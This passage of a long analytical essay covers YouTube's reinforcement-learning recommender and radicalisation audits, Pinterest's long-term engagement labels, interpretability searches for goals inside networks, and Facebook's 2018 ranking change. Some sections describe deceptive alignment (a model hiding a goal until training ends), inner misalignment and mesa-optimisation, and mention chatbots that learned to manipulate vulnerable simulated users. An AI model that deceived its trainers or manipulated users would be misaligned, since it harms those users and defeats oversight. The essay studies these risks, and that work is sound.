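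"State" is a technical term in reinforcement learning, and in Chen's paper it means the running summary of a user's interests. That summary changes whenever the user watches something, so the remark is less sinister than it sounds. The remark still has some substance, though, because the summary also changes when the user's interests do.

The published experiments partly support the spokesman. When the engineers added the correction for logged data, the share of suggestions from outside the old system's favourites nearly tripled. Viewing time didn't change significantly, although people watched 0.53% more videos. A further correction, which accounted for recommending a whole page of videos instead of one, raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against adding such gains together, because each improved system became the baseline for the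 next test.

More importantly, the old and new versions in each test used the same reward. The gains came from learning better from logs, and none of these experiments measured what the 4-to-10-hour horizon contributed. So the 0.85% gain is not evidence that planning ahead made anyone addicted. But the spokesman's explanation is incomplete, because a system meant only to predict accurately wouldn't need to credit a video with the next several hours of viewing.

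The article's main example doesn't fit the claim well either. Caleb Cain drifted into far-right politics after YouTube recommended a self-help video by a far-right talk-show host in late 2014. By the article's account, his transformation was complete on election night in 2016. If the reinforcement learner was the best launch of the two years before February 2019, it presumably arrived after the election. The older system may well have fed his new interest, but it could have done so just by predicting what he would watch.

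### What the recommender adds to what people seek out

Most audits of YouTube test whether its recommendations lead people to more partisan or extreme videos, not whether the recommender has a strategy. Even the first question is hard to answer, because what people watch depends on both what the site offers and what they want.

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues replaced human users with 100,000 automated accounts. They trained each account on 100 videos from one of five political positions, then recorded what YouTube recommended. For accounts trained on very right-wing videos, the top homepage recommendation was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for accounts trained on very left-wing videos was 58%.

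The accounts then followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average slant of the like-minded videos moved only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79 on the far right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the far left. Channels that earlier researchers had labelled conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic became more common along the way. They never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but up to 40% of the very right-wing accounts encountered at least one.

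These numbers don't show what the recommender adds, because a real person with the same history might have chosen something more extreme. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared recommendations with real users' choices in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used the histories of 125 real users, most of them heavy viewers of far-right videos, and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from each history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the user's history. The other three followed recommendations, one taking the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

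On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real user had. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003. Centrist users showed hardly any gap.

The two audits are compatible, because a homepage can be full of right-wing videos and still be milder than what the user would have chosen. A predictor would tend to produce this pattern, since it has limited data about any one person and supplements it with data on what similar people watch.

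Hosseinmardi and colleagues also switched some bots from watching far-right videos to watching centrist ones. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, whether the bot had first watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. A recommender trying to keep someone on the far right would presumably have kept recommending far-right videos for longer, at least in the sidebar.

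*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in the second half of 2020 and the recommendations shown beside each video. A small group with high racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of "alternative" and extremist channels, and they often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Only 3% of participants who subscribed to none of these channels watched a video from one of them after YouTube recommended it.

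An earlier recommendation may have prompted a user's choice to subscribe, just as X's algorithm led people to follow activists whose posts they then kept seeing. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues call their 3% figure a lower bound and note that susceptible people may have been radicalised before 2019. Nyhan told Newswise that YouTube still hosts these videos for free and steers subscribers towards them.

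Creators also influence what people watch. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) compared 52 Americans who became markedly more willing to support illegal or violent political action over a year with 286 whose views changed little. The videos the first group watched contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. But both measures fell in that group's viewing during the year, which is hard to reconcile with a feed that kept escalating. Changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what people watched, although for anger, the first group's viewing also influenced what channels produced.

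A recommender can increase its reward by changing people only if its recommendations do change them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of them, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose from four recommendations, up to four times. For some people, two of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, and for others three did. The fourth experiment showed people a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed the same.

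The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. They reduced the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points. Opinions hardly changed. The only significant effects were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in the same study. The sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than the steady ones.

Slanted recommendations affected watch time more than opinions, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. In one study, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer if their recommendations were slanted. In another, where sessions averaged 23 minutes, moderates who began with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner if theirs were. A recommender that maximises watch time could exploit these differences by learning which people enjoy one-sided videos, without changing anyone's opinion.

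### How much a null result rules out

*Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, found that six of seven studies on extremism implicated the recommender in creating paths to extremist videos. But it is harder to show that these paths lead people to videos they wouldn't have watched anyway, and the studies that compare recommendations with people's own choices mostly find little or no push towards extremes.

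One explanation is that YouTube never had a strategy for changing people's politics. The technical record makes this plausible. The reinforcement learner's reward covered only the next 4 to 10 hours, it gave no credit to videos that people ignored, and another model made the final selection. The experiments by Liu and colleagues fit this explanation better than their short length suggests. They can't rule out that months of slanted recommendations change people, but a recommender with such a short horizon has no incentive to cause a change that would raise its reward only months later.

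The audits could also have missed a strategy because they measured politics, while the recommender's reward was engagement. If it had learned that people interested in watch repair stay up late watching videos, it might have steered thousands of users toward that interest, and measures of partisanship would not have detected it. An average can also hide a policy that treats a few people differently, as when chatbots learned to manipulate only the 2% of simulated users who were vulnerable. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had only 17 histories in their most extreme category.

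Bots also can't be persuaded by what they watch, but this limits an audit less than it might seem. The simulated news recommender acted on click counts alone, so it would have used the same strategy on a bot, and an observer would have seen unpopular items first and popular ones later. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found practically no trend of this kind in partisanship over their 60 videos. But their bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and a strategy that depends on someone coming back next week might look different at that speed.

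Some recent audits are even less suited to finding a strategy, because they were designed for other purposes. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) sent bots with no viewing history through YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign, and had each follow autoplay for four more videos. That can show what YouTube recommends to a new user, but not what it recommends to someone who has used it for a year. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) sets out a test of whether reading news on other sites changes a visitor's YouTube homepage. If it does, a bot that copies only a person's YouTube history lacks some of the data that affects that person's recommendations.

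Finally, the recommender may have had a strategy that YouTube later removed. In 2019 the company changed its algorithm to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and later claimed that watch time from such recommendations had fallen by half. All the audits described here collected their recommendations after that change, and nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system.

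Researchers could have tested this last explanation by checking what the recommender showed in place of borderline videos. A persistent strategy, in the sense used earlier, finds other means when someone blocks the usual ones. If the recommender had been using borderline videos to keep people watching, it should have replaced them with other material that had the same effect on later viewing, whereas if it had only been predicting clicks, it should have moved on to whatever people were next most likely to watch. Telling these apart requires data on how each kind of video affects later viewing, which YouTube has but auditors don't.

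Together, the audits are fairly good evidence that YouTube's recommender hasn't pushed typical users towards political extremes since 2019, but weak evidence about whether it has learned any strategy. The most direct test would be for YouTube to train two versions of the reinforcement learner, one with the usual horizon and one that counts only the current video, and compare what they show people. The published experiments don't include this comparison.

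### Later engagement as a training label

Engineers have since found other ways to lengthen the horizon. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends YouTube's method so that the correction covers several consecutive recommendations. A video's credit then depends more on what the new policy would show next, which removes one obstacle to learning a sequence of recommendations. The method still does not account for how the new policy changes which states users end up in, because nobody can compute that in practice.

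Pinterest optimizes for long-term engagement without reinforcement learning. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) say in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and is hard to transfer between parts of the site. They instead turn later engagement into a label that an ordinary supervised model can learn to predict. Users move from one pin (an image they can save) to the next along a trail that the engineers call a "rabbit hole". When a user opens a pin, the label adds up what she saves, downloads or screenshots in the rest of the session, with less credit for later actions.

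They chose these labels by studying people who had been active at most one day a week. About 4% later used the site at least three days a week, and deep exploration and saving were among the best predictors of this increase. People also returned two or three hours sooner after longer sessions. The engineers acknowledge that this evidence is observational, so some people may have saved more because they were already becoming more interested in the site.

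The ranker then adds the new prediction to the old ones in a weighted sum. Suppose pin A has a 10% chance of a save now and leads to 0.3 later saves on average, while pin B has a 6% chance and leads to 0.8. If only immediate saves count, A ranks first. B ranks first once each later save counts for more than 0.08 of an immediate one. At a weight of 0.2, for example, B scores 0.22 and A scores 0.16.

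Choosing B trades some immediate engagement for more later. Studies of X's feed never looked for this sign of a strategy. The loss is small because the engineers choose weights that keep immediate engagement steady overall. The gains are small too, with the new labels raising the number of sessions with a meaningful action by up to 0.36% in live tests.

Another of Pinterest's rewards is for broadening people's interests. When a user engages with a pin unlike her established interests, the example counts double in training. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%. In YouTube's training, a change of taste counted only if it led to more viewing soon afterwards. Pinterest's engineers, by contrast, wanted people to develop new interests and built that aim into the training.

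Pinterest's ranker would probably score higher for later engagement than the old ranker did on the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, but this doesn't show that it now cares about the future. The network's task has barely changed. It used to predict whether someone would save a pin, and now it also predicts a number that happens to describe the rest of the session. It can do this well without representing how one pin leads to another, just as the simulated recommender's table predicted clicks without representing anyone's politics.

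The network may not distinguish pins that cause long sessions from pins that only precede them. People planning a wedding save a lot of pins, so a picture of a table setting will tend to get a high label even if it prolongs nobody's session. The model receives each user's history, which helps, but labels taken from ordinary logs can't fully separate causing a long session from preceding one. If table settings stopped prolonging sessions but people planning weddings kept saving just as many pins, the ranker would keep promoting table settings. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, it would have failed to adapt to a change in the effects of its actions.

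The devaluation test gives different results for different rewards. If Pinterest stopped valuing later saves, an engineer could set their weight to zero and the order of pins would change on the next request. New interests have no such weight, because the ranker learned to favour them from its training examples. If Pinterest stopped valuing them, the ranker would go on favouring unfamiliar pins until someone retrained it.

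Pinterest's engineers added a penalty for pins that people open and abandon within a second. The overall numbers improved, but over a longer period less frequent users became less engaged and less likely to return. The ranker had no way to detect that the penalty was driving people away. Staff traced the problem to the one-second threshold and cut it to half a second for those users. When they reran the test, both groups improved.

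The training loop, however, does become more directed at later engagement. Each label records what followed a pin under the previous ranker. The new ranker changes what people see next, and the next labels record the result. Over many rounds, the loop can produce sequences that no single version planned. This is close to how reinforcement learning improves a policy, except that the steps are spread across retraining runs.

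Newer designs could move more of this into the network. Generative recommenders produce recommendations much as a language model produces words, and some combine several stages of the usual pipeline in one model with billions of parameters. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest say that optimising for retention remains difficult in such systems. If engineers do so by training the whole model on later engagement, there may be no separate weight left to change. Such a recommender would fail the devaluation test, as the simulated one did.

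## Looking for a goal inside the network

If engineers train a whole recommender on later engagement, no configuration file lists what it favors. Researchers can investigate whether it has a goal by observing its behavior or by looking inside the network for a part that works as one.

### What the network would have to contain

A ranking network computes a score from a user's history and a clip through thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The mechanistic criterion requires that some pattern in these activations represent an outcome, such as a longer session or a changed taste, and that editing the pattern redirect the ranking accordingly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that such edits are fragile. Their effects depend on the layer and the strength of the edit, and editing one feature can activate another correlated with it.

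A click forecast seems to pass the test for a goal too easily. It represents an outcome, and raising a clip's forecast from 2% to 20% moves the clip up, but that edit changes only what the system predicts about one clip. Suppose a network forecasts that clip A will lead to a 40-minute session and leave the user restless, while clip B will lead to 30 minutes and leave her content. Cutting A's forecast to 20 minutes puts B first and affects no other clip. Ranking by contentment instead of minutes also puts B first, but it reorders every other pair by the same standard and leaves all the forecasts unchanged. A goal has to work like this ranking standard. In X's ranker, the scoring weights do so, and they sit outside the Phoenix network. A goal inside a network would be an internal counterpart of those weights.

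Abel and Ho also suggest checking whether goals combine properly. A rat might have learned one route to a big cheese by way of a small blue one, and another by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals and then planning gives a route that collects all three. A ranker that only blends learned habits should make the same kind of mistake as the rat that averages its routes when asked to serve two outcomes at once.

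### Why the training objective doesn't settle it

In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computation led to the choice, whether it concerned watch time, familiar channels or bright thumbnails. So reward can shape a model without becoming what the model pursues. The model might still come to pursue reward, because a network that represents future watch time could get more reward in unfamiliar situations. We can't tell which has happened from the reward function alone.

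*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares the problem to an image classifier that learns "white means dog" because the rule works on its training photographs. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system competently pursues the wrong thing in new conditions, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

A more specific possibility is that the model runs its own search, with an objective that may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues named this mesa-optimisation in 2019. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives the example of evolution, which selected humans for leaving offspring, though humans act for pleasure, love and curiosity. A represented goal doesn't require any such search, since a network could respond to an internal marker for "long session" by reflex.

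*Institutional AI* (2026) gives reasons to expect mesa-optimisers in capable systems. A short search procedure can produce very complex behaviour, so training that favours compact solutions may favour search, and some tasks are hard to do without planning. However, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) cites evidence that one common type of deep network learns mostly through short, fairly independent paths, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. Both arguments depend on the task. Predicting whether someone will click on a clip doesn't obviously require search, but planning an evening's viewing might.

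The quarrel clips can illustrate the difference between outer and inner misalignment. Suppose a company wants contented users but trains its ranker on session length. Quarrels make people restless, and restless people stay longer, so a ranker that pursues session length will show quarrels. This is outer misalignment, because the ranker does what it was trained to do and the fault lies in the objective the company chose.

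Suppose the ranker has instead come to pursue restlessness in users, which always accompanied long sessions in training. The company then adds a pause after 20 minutes, and restless users leave at that point while calm ones keep watching. A ranker that pursued session length would switch to calm clips once its forecasts reflected the change. This one would keep agitating people, and if moderators removed clips of quarrels, it would show frightening news instead. This is inner misalignment, and it is how a ranker with a goal of its own would behave.

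From the outside, that ranker is easy to confuse with one that is out of date, because both keep showing quarrels after the pause arrives. Someone who could read the network's internal forecasts could tell them apart. If the network still forecasts 40 minutes for a quarrel, it is out of date and needs retraining. If it forecasts 20 minutes for the quarrel and 30 for the calm clip but still ranks the quarrel first, it is pursuing something other than session length.

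A model that understood its own training might also hide such a goal by behaving well until training ended. *Deep Learning for Physicists* calls this deceptive alignment. A ranker whose only inputs are clips and clicks has little information from which to learn that it is being trained.

### A maze network and its cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), is the clearest search for a goal inside a network. Earlier researchers had trained the 3.5-million-parameter network to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner region of a maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. Three distances, including the distance from the decision point to the cheese,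 predicted the choice 82.4% of the time, whereas always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a rough map of the maze. In eleven of them, the high values followed the cheese. When Mini and colleagues replaced the values in those eleven with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11%. They could often send the network to a chosen region by raising a single activation out of 32,768. Moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

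Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. The name is fair in one sense, since the channels mark the place the network heads for. But the edit works like a false report of where the cheese is, which would also send a hungry person the wrong way. The edit doesn't make the network seek something other than cheese. The researchers also found circuits only for the cheese, not for the corner, the unintended goal.

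### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that had learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in model of what moves do. They first trained simple probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than the same probes trained on the board itself. The researchers then watched the plans form and found that routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

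Finally, they edited the network's plans in specially built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the activations so that the network would represent the long route as its plan. The network then solved the level by the long route in 56% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer and the type of level. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 4% to 34% of cases.

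Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found 59 channels that store future moves. Blocking these channels' memory from one step to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They also found the weights that extend a path one square at a time and prune it when it meets an obstacle. Strengthening those weights by a factor of 1.4 let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

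So training on reward can produce internal planning, which answers some of the doubts about mesa-optimisation. But this network processes its activations several times before each move, and failing to look ahead in Sokoban is often costly. A ranker that predicts an immediate response in a single pass has neither feature. The edits also changed the network's plan but not its purpose, since it still pushed the boxes onto the targets.

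### Reading goal-directedness from activations

Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness in general, without first naming a goal. Their idea is that a system trained on sparse rewards, which arrive in only a few situations, has to look further ahead than one that gets feedback everywhere. They train a classifier to tell which kind of training a system had. If it gives a probability P that the training was sparse, the system's goal-directedness is

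G = P / (1 − P)

so a classifier that is 80% sure gives a score of 4.

They tested this on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. One version learned from its errors on a single random token (a word or part of a word) in each example, and another from its errors on every token. A classifier trained on their activations for one set of mathematics problems could also tell the two versions apart when they were trained on a different set. It correctly placed models trained on ten tokens per example between the two.

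Still, the classifier detects how a model was trained, and inferring what the model pursues takes a further argument. Correcting a language model on one token instead of all of them doesn't obviously make it look ahead. The results were also less clear in a taxi-driving game, where looking ahead does matter. The classifier labeled agents trained on the game's normal, fairly sparse reward as densely trained, and Xu and Rivera call those tests inconclusive. For a ranker, the method might distinguish a network trained on whether users return next month from one trained on clicks, but the engineers would already know which signal they had used.

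Arghal and colleagues also compared the moves of their maze-solving language model, GPT-OSS-20B, with the rough map they had decoded from it. The map was right about roughly 70% of squares and usually placed the model and its target within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. In those cases the model may have been pursuing its target using an inaccurate map, though judged by behaviour alone the moves would count as failures. Some of these moves must have matched the map by luck, because on many squares more than one of the four moves leads towards the target.

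The model's internal representations also changed as it reasoned. A probe could predict its next move 42% of the time before it started reasoning and 66% of the time just before it acted, but by then its internal map had become less accurate. Probe accuracy fell quickly for moves further ahead. The best probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time, though guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time.

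The evidence is weakest on whether the map causes the model's moves. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a maze where the target or the model was in a different place, the moves changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once. Since the map can be read from one layer but not usefully edited there, it might be a by-product of the computation that chooses the moves. It might also be spread so widely that editing one layer leaves enough copies intact to guide the moves. Arghal and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

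### What researchers have found in recommenders

Most recent work on how recommenders work internally uses sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied a sparse autoencoder to small transformers that predict the next film or song in a user's history. They found features for horror, science fiction, Japanese animation, the *Star Wars* series and films of the 1980s. The best feature for each film genre had an average correlation of 0.44 with that genre, compared with 0.20 for the best neuron. The features also affected the output. Greatly increasing the science-fiction feature made one user's whole list science fiction,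 though it still leaned towards the action films and thrillers she had been getting. Another user's science fiction disappeared when the feature was greatly reduced.

This edit redirects behaviour, as required, but it does so by changing the network's estimate of the user. The network now recommends science fiction because it processes her history as that of a science fiction viewer. This explanation involves no outcome, such as her staying longer or coming to like the genre more.

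Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, work at Amazon on the lists of numbers that stand for users. They argue that such a list is roughly a weighted sum of a few types of behaviour, for example

user ≈ 0.7 × dog lover + 0.3 × new parent

To test this, they invented 100,000 shoppers from 75 types and checked whether sparse autoencoders could recover the types. The autoencoders mostly did, and the features again describe people. This check was useful because other researchers have found that partly random autoencoders can do as well as trained ones on language models.

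*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) does similar work on the numbers that represent items. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) studies a common design where one network processes users, another processes items, and the system computes relevance only by combining the two. Anyone looking for a goal in such a system would have to study the combination, because the item network has no information about how a clip would affect a particular person.

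The closest thing to a trait of the model itself is a bias towards popular items, which affects everyone's recommendations, whatever their tastes. Klenitskiy and colleagues describe work that found neurons carrying signals about item popularity and adjusted them to reduce this bias. But popularity is a property of an item, and favouring popular items is more like a habit than the pursuit of a result.

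None of these studies looks for an outcome that the recommender steers towards, and apparently nobody has published one that does. This is understandable, because researchers have tried these tools mostly on the recommenders least likely to have goals. Klenitskiy and colleagues' models, for example, learned to predict the next item in a fixed log, so their training didn't reward them for affecting anyone.

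### An experiment on a sequence-based ranker

A better candidate would be a small transformer that chooses a user's next clip based on her history and is trained by reinforcement learning to lengthen sessions. The experimenter would need simulated users, at least at first, because she has to know how each clip affects each person.

Suppose restless users stay longer, and the same clip affects different users differently. Clips of quarrels agitate half the users and calm the rest, while clips of cello lessons agitate some users in each half and calm the others. The network can infer each user's reactions from her history. If clips affected everyone the same way, the network could learn that some clips are "exciting" without representing anything about the user's future state. The experimenter also trains a twin network on immediate clicks alone.

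The first step is to probe both networks for whether a candidate clip will leave the user restless. Her present mood is useful for the twin's task because it affects whether she clicks now, but her mood after the clip is not. If the probe predicts her later mood much more accurately from the session-trained network than from the twin or the raw history, the session-trained network represents how its choice would affect her.

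The experimenter then takes two clips the user is equally likely to click, one agitating and one calming, and swaps the network's internal forecasts of her mood after each. If the ranking follows the swap, and random edits of the same size have no such effect, the ranking depends on those forecasts. As with the cheese in the maze network, this shows only that the network uses the forecasts.

The decisive step is a devaluation test. The experimenter changes the simulation so that restless users leave early, then briefly retrains the network on quarrels alone, with users who are agitated by them. The experimenter then stops the learning and offers cello lessons.

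| What the network has learned to value | Quarrels, for users they agitate | Cello lessons, for users they agitate | Cello lessons, for users they calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular clips | shown less | no change | no change |
| Anything that used to do well | shown less | shown less | shown less |
| A restless user | shown less | shown less | shown as much or more |

If the network represents a goal, we should expect the pattern in the last row. The network would have had no new experience of cello lessons, so it could produce this pattern only by combining a new value for restlessness with what it had already learned about who gets restless. The experimenter should also check that the network's forecasts of mood haven't changed. If it now wrongly forecasts that cello lessons calm everyone, the retraining has damaged its knowledge, and the result provides little evidence about its goal.

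A small network might fail this test where a recommender with billions of parameters would pass, so a negative result wouldn't rule out a goal in larger systems. A platform could run a version of the test on its own ranker if it showed some clips at random to learn their effects on people and had a way to measure restlessness.

### Whether a goal can take too many forms

Rajcic and Søgaard would expect this search to fail, because they think the same goal can take too many forms. In their experiment, a classifier couldn't identify small networks' tasks from the raw weights. This is weaker evidence against the search than it sounds, because the tasks were to separate two clouds of points, which doesn't involve bringing anything about. The classifier was also given only weights, although what a network does depends on how its weights work together. For example, a network that multiplies its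 input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as one that multiplies it by −2 and then by −3. To a classifier that treats each weight separately, these networks look opposite, but running them shows that they are equivalent. The mechanistic studies read activations, which are produced as the network runs, and the best of them then make edits.

Those studies also directly test whether goals vary too much to find. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at four more Sokoban networks, trained independently from different random starting points, and found the same kinds of channels and path-extending weights. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network with a different design. The forms goals take vary less than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, at least among networks that learn the same game. Even if every network stored its goal differently, researchers could still find each goal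 by studying that network, although no single detector would work on all of them.

Their other objection is harder to dismiss. A mouse may search for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow, so its goal depends partly on its surroundings. Similarly, in the proposed experiment, a state that seems to represent restlessness might instead track fast scrolling. An experimenter can separate the two by simulating users who scroll fast when they are calm, but there will always be another closely correlated feature to rule out.

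Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked how far the animal had got through a task, whatever the goal was. A ranker might similarly represent that a session is a third of the way through and choose what usually comes next, without any state that represents a long session. A probe for that outcome would miss this progress tracking, though the feed might keep people watching just as reliably.

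### Whether stable behaviour is enough

Dennett and others judge whether a system has a goal by how well that goal predicts its behaviour, and by this test that last ranker already has one. On Abel and Ho's account, the ranker must represent the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trace the disagreement to whether a reason is an internal cause of an action or the best explanation anyone can give of the action.

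The maze network poses a difficulty for people who identify a system's goals from its behaviour alone. Throughout its training, going to the cheese and going to the corner were nearly the same thing, so its consistent behaviour fitted either goal. Defenders of the behavioural approach can answer that the training mazes were too narrow a sample, and that moving the cheese, which is itself a behavioural test, revealed the difference. That answer works well for mazes but less well for a feed, where nobody can test every change in advance and where an internal state might show what the system would do before it did it.

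The simulated news recommender is a difficult case for those who say a goal must be represented inside the system. Its table of click estimates held nothing about anyone's politics, yet it reliably polarised partisans, and a definition that says it had no goal does not help those users. Those who require a representation can reply that the table could not have adapted to a change in means. If right-wing items had stopped annoying left-wing users and some new kind of item had begun to, the recommender would have needed retraining from scratch.

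So the real disagreement between the two camps is about systems that keep reaching an outcome when the usual means disappear. A table could do that only if it already had an entry for every case. A network of limited size that did it with clips and users it had never encountered would have to rely on something general about how clips affect people. It would then be likely to have an internal state that stands for the outcome, though the mice show that this state needn't take the form a probe expects. If a ranker doesn't do this, whether to say it has a simple goal or a strong habit is mostly a matter of wording.

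## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the addiction lawsuits

Goals are easy to find in the slides and emails of the companies that run recommenders, though researchers have not yet found one inside a recommender's network. Someone who blames the company would look to those documents for evidence. Facebook's record is the fullest because Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to regulators and journalists in 2021, and lawsuits have since made more public.

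### Thirty points for a comment

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than they used to. Internal documents that Metz described for CNN Business show that in December the company decided to respond by ranking News Feed posts on "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and that it launched the change early in 2018. The MSI metric gave points for different responses. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the points from The Wall Street Journal: 1 for a like; 5 for an emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation; and 30 for a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected.

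The emoji reactions were "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that each had counted for five likes since 2017, regardless of the emotion it expressed. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so it shows that a post made a stronger impression.

Suppose the ranker predicts that a user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's baby photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For a post about abortion, it predicts a 5% chance of a like, 4% of an angry face and 3% of a comment. With a like worth 1 point, an angry face 5 and a comment 30, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 and the abortion post scores 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.15. Press coverage focused on the angry face, but the comment accounts for most of the abortion post's score. If the angry face were worth nothing,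 the abortion post would still win by 0.95 to 0.60, and the photo would come first only if a comment were also worth less than 12.5 points.

According to Gizmodo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to favour personal connection. He said in January 2018 that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The internal charts of falling engagement suggest a commercial motive. Both motives could be real, since a manager can worry that a decline in conversation will hurt the business and also think that conversation is good for people. The company wanted more interactions and was apparently willing to accept less time spent on Facebook to get them, which counts against the idea that it simply wanted to maximise time spent.

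### Publishers and parties adapt

People who post for a living soon noticed which posts the new formula favored. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, had written to a Facebook official about a post listing things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. The post drew about 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

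Political parties in Europe told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the algorithm change. This is the team's own account, and the party may have had other reasons to post more negative content, but it had little to gain from telling Facebook this.

A hypothetical example shows how much this adaptation could matter. Suppose the ranker shows each negative post to twice as many people as each positive one. If half of the party's posts are negative, those posts get two-thirds of its views. When the party moves to 80% negative posts, their share rises to eight-ninths. If Facebook then made the ranker show both kinds equally, negative posts would still get 80% of the views until the party changed what it posted, compared with the 50% they would have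 gotten before it adapted.

The state of the feed a year later is poor evidence of what the ranker was doing. Nieman Lab describes a 2019 report which found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages, with Fox News drawing nearly twice as many as anyone else. Part of that came from the formula and part from editors, who chose their own stories and had learned to write for the formula.

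### Warnings and repairs

Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*, an extract from Merrill and Oremus's article, quotes a Facebook employee who warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

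They and others proposed several fixes, including changing the emoji weights and removing a boost that the ranker gave to posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Merrill and Oremus's article and The Wall Street Journal's reporting describe these proposals.

| Proposed repair | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Count all emoji reactions for less | cut them from five likes to four in 2018, and to one and a half in 2020 |
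| Count anger for less than other emoji | declined in 2019, then set anger to zero in September 2020 |
| Demote posts with disproportionate anger | adopted in April 2019, with unclear effects |
| Remove the boost for long chains of reshares | adopted for civic and health posts in spring 2020, but not across the board |

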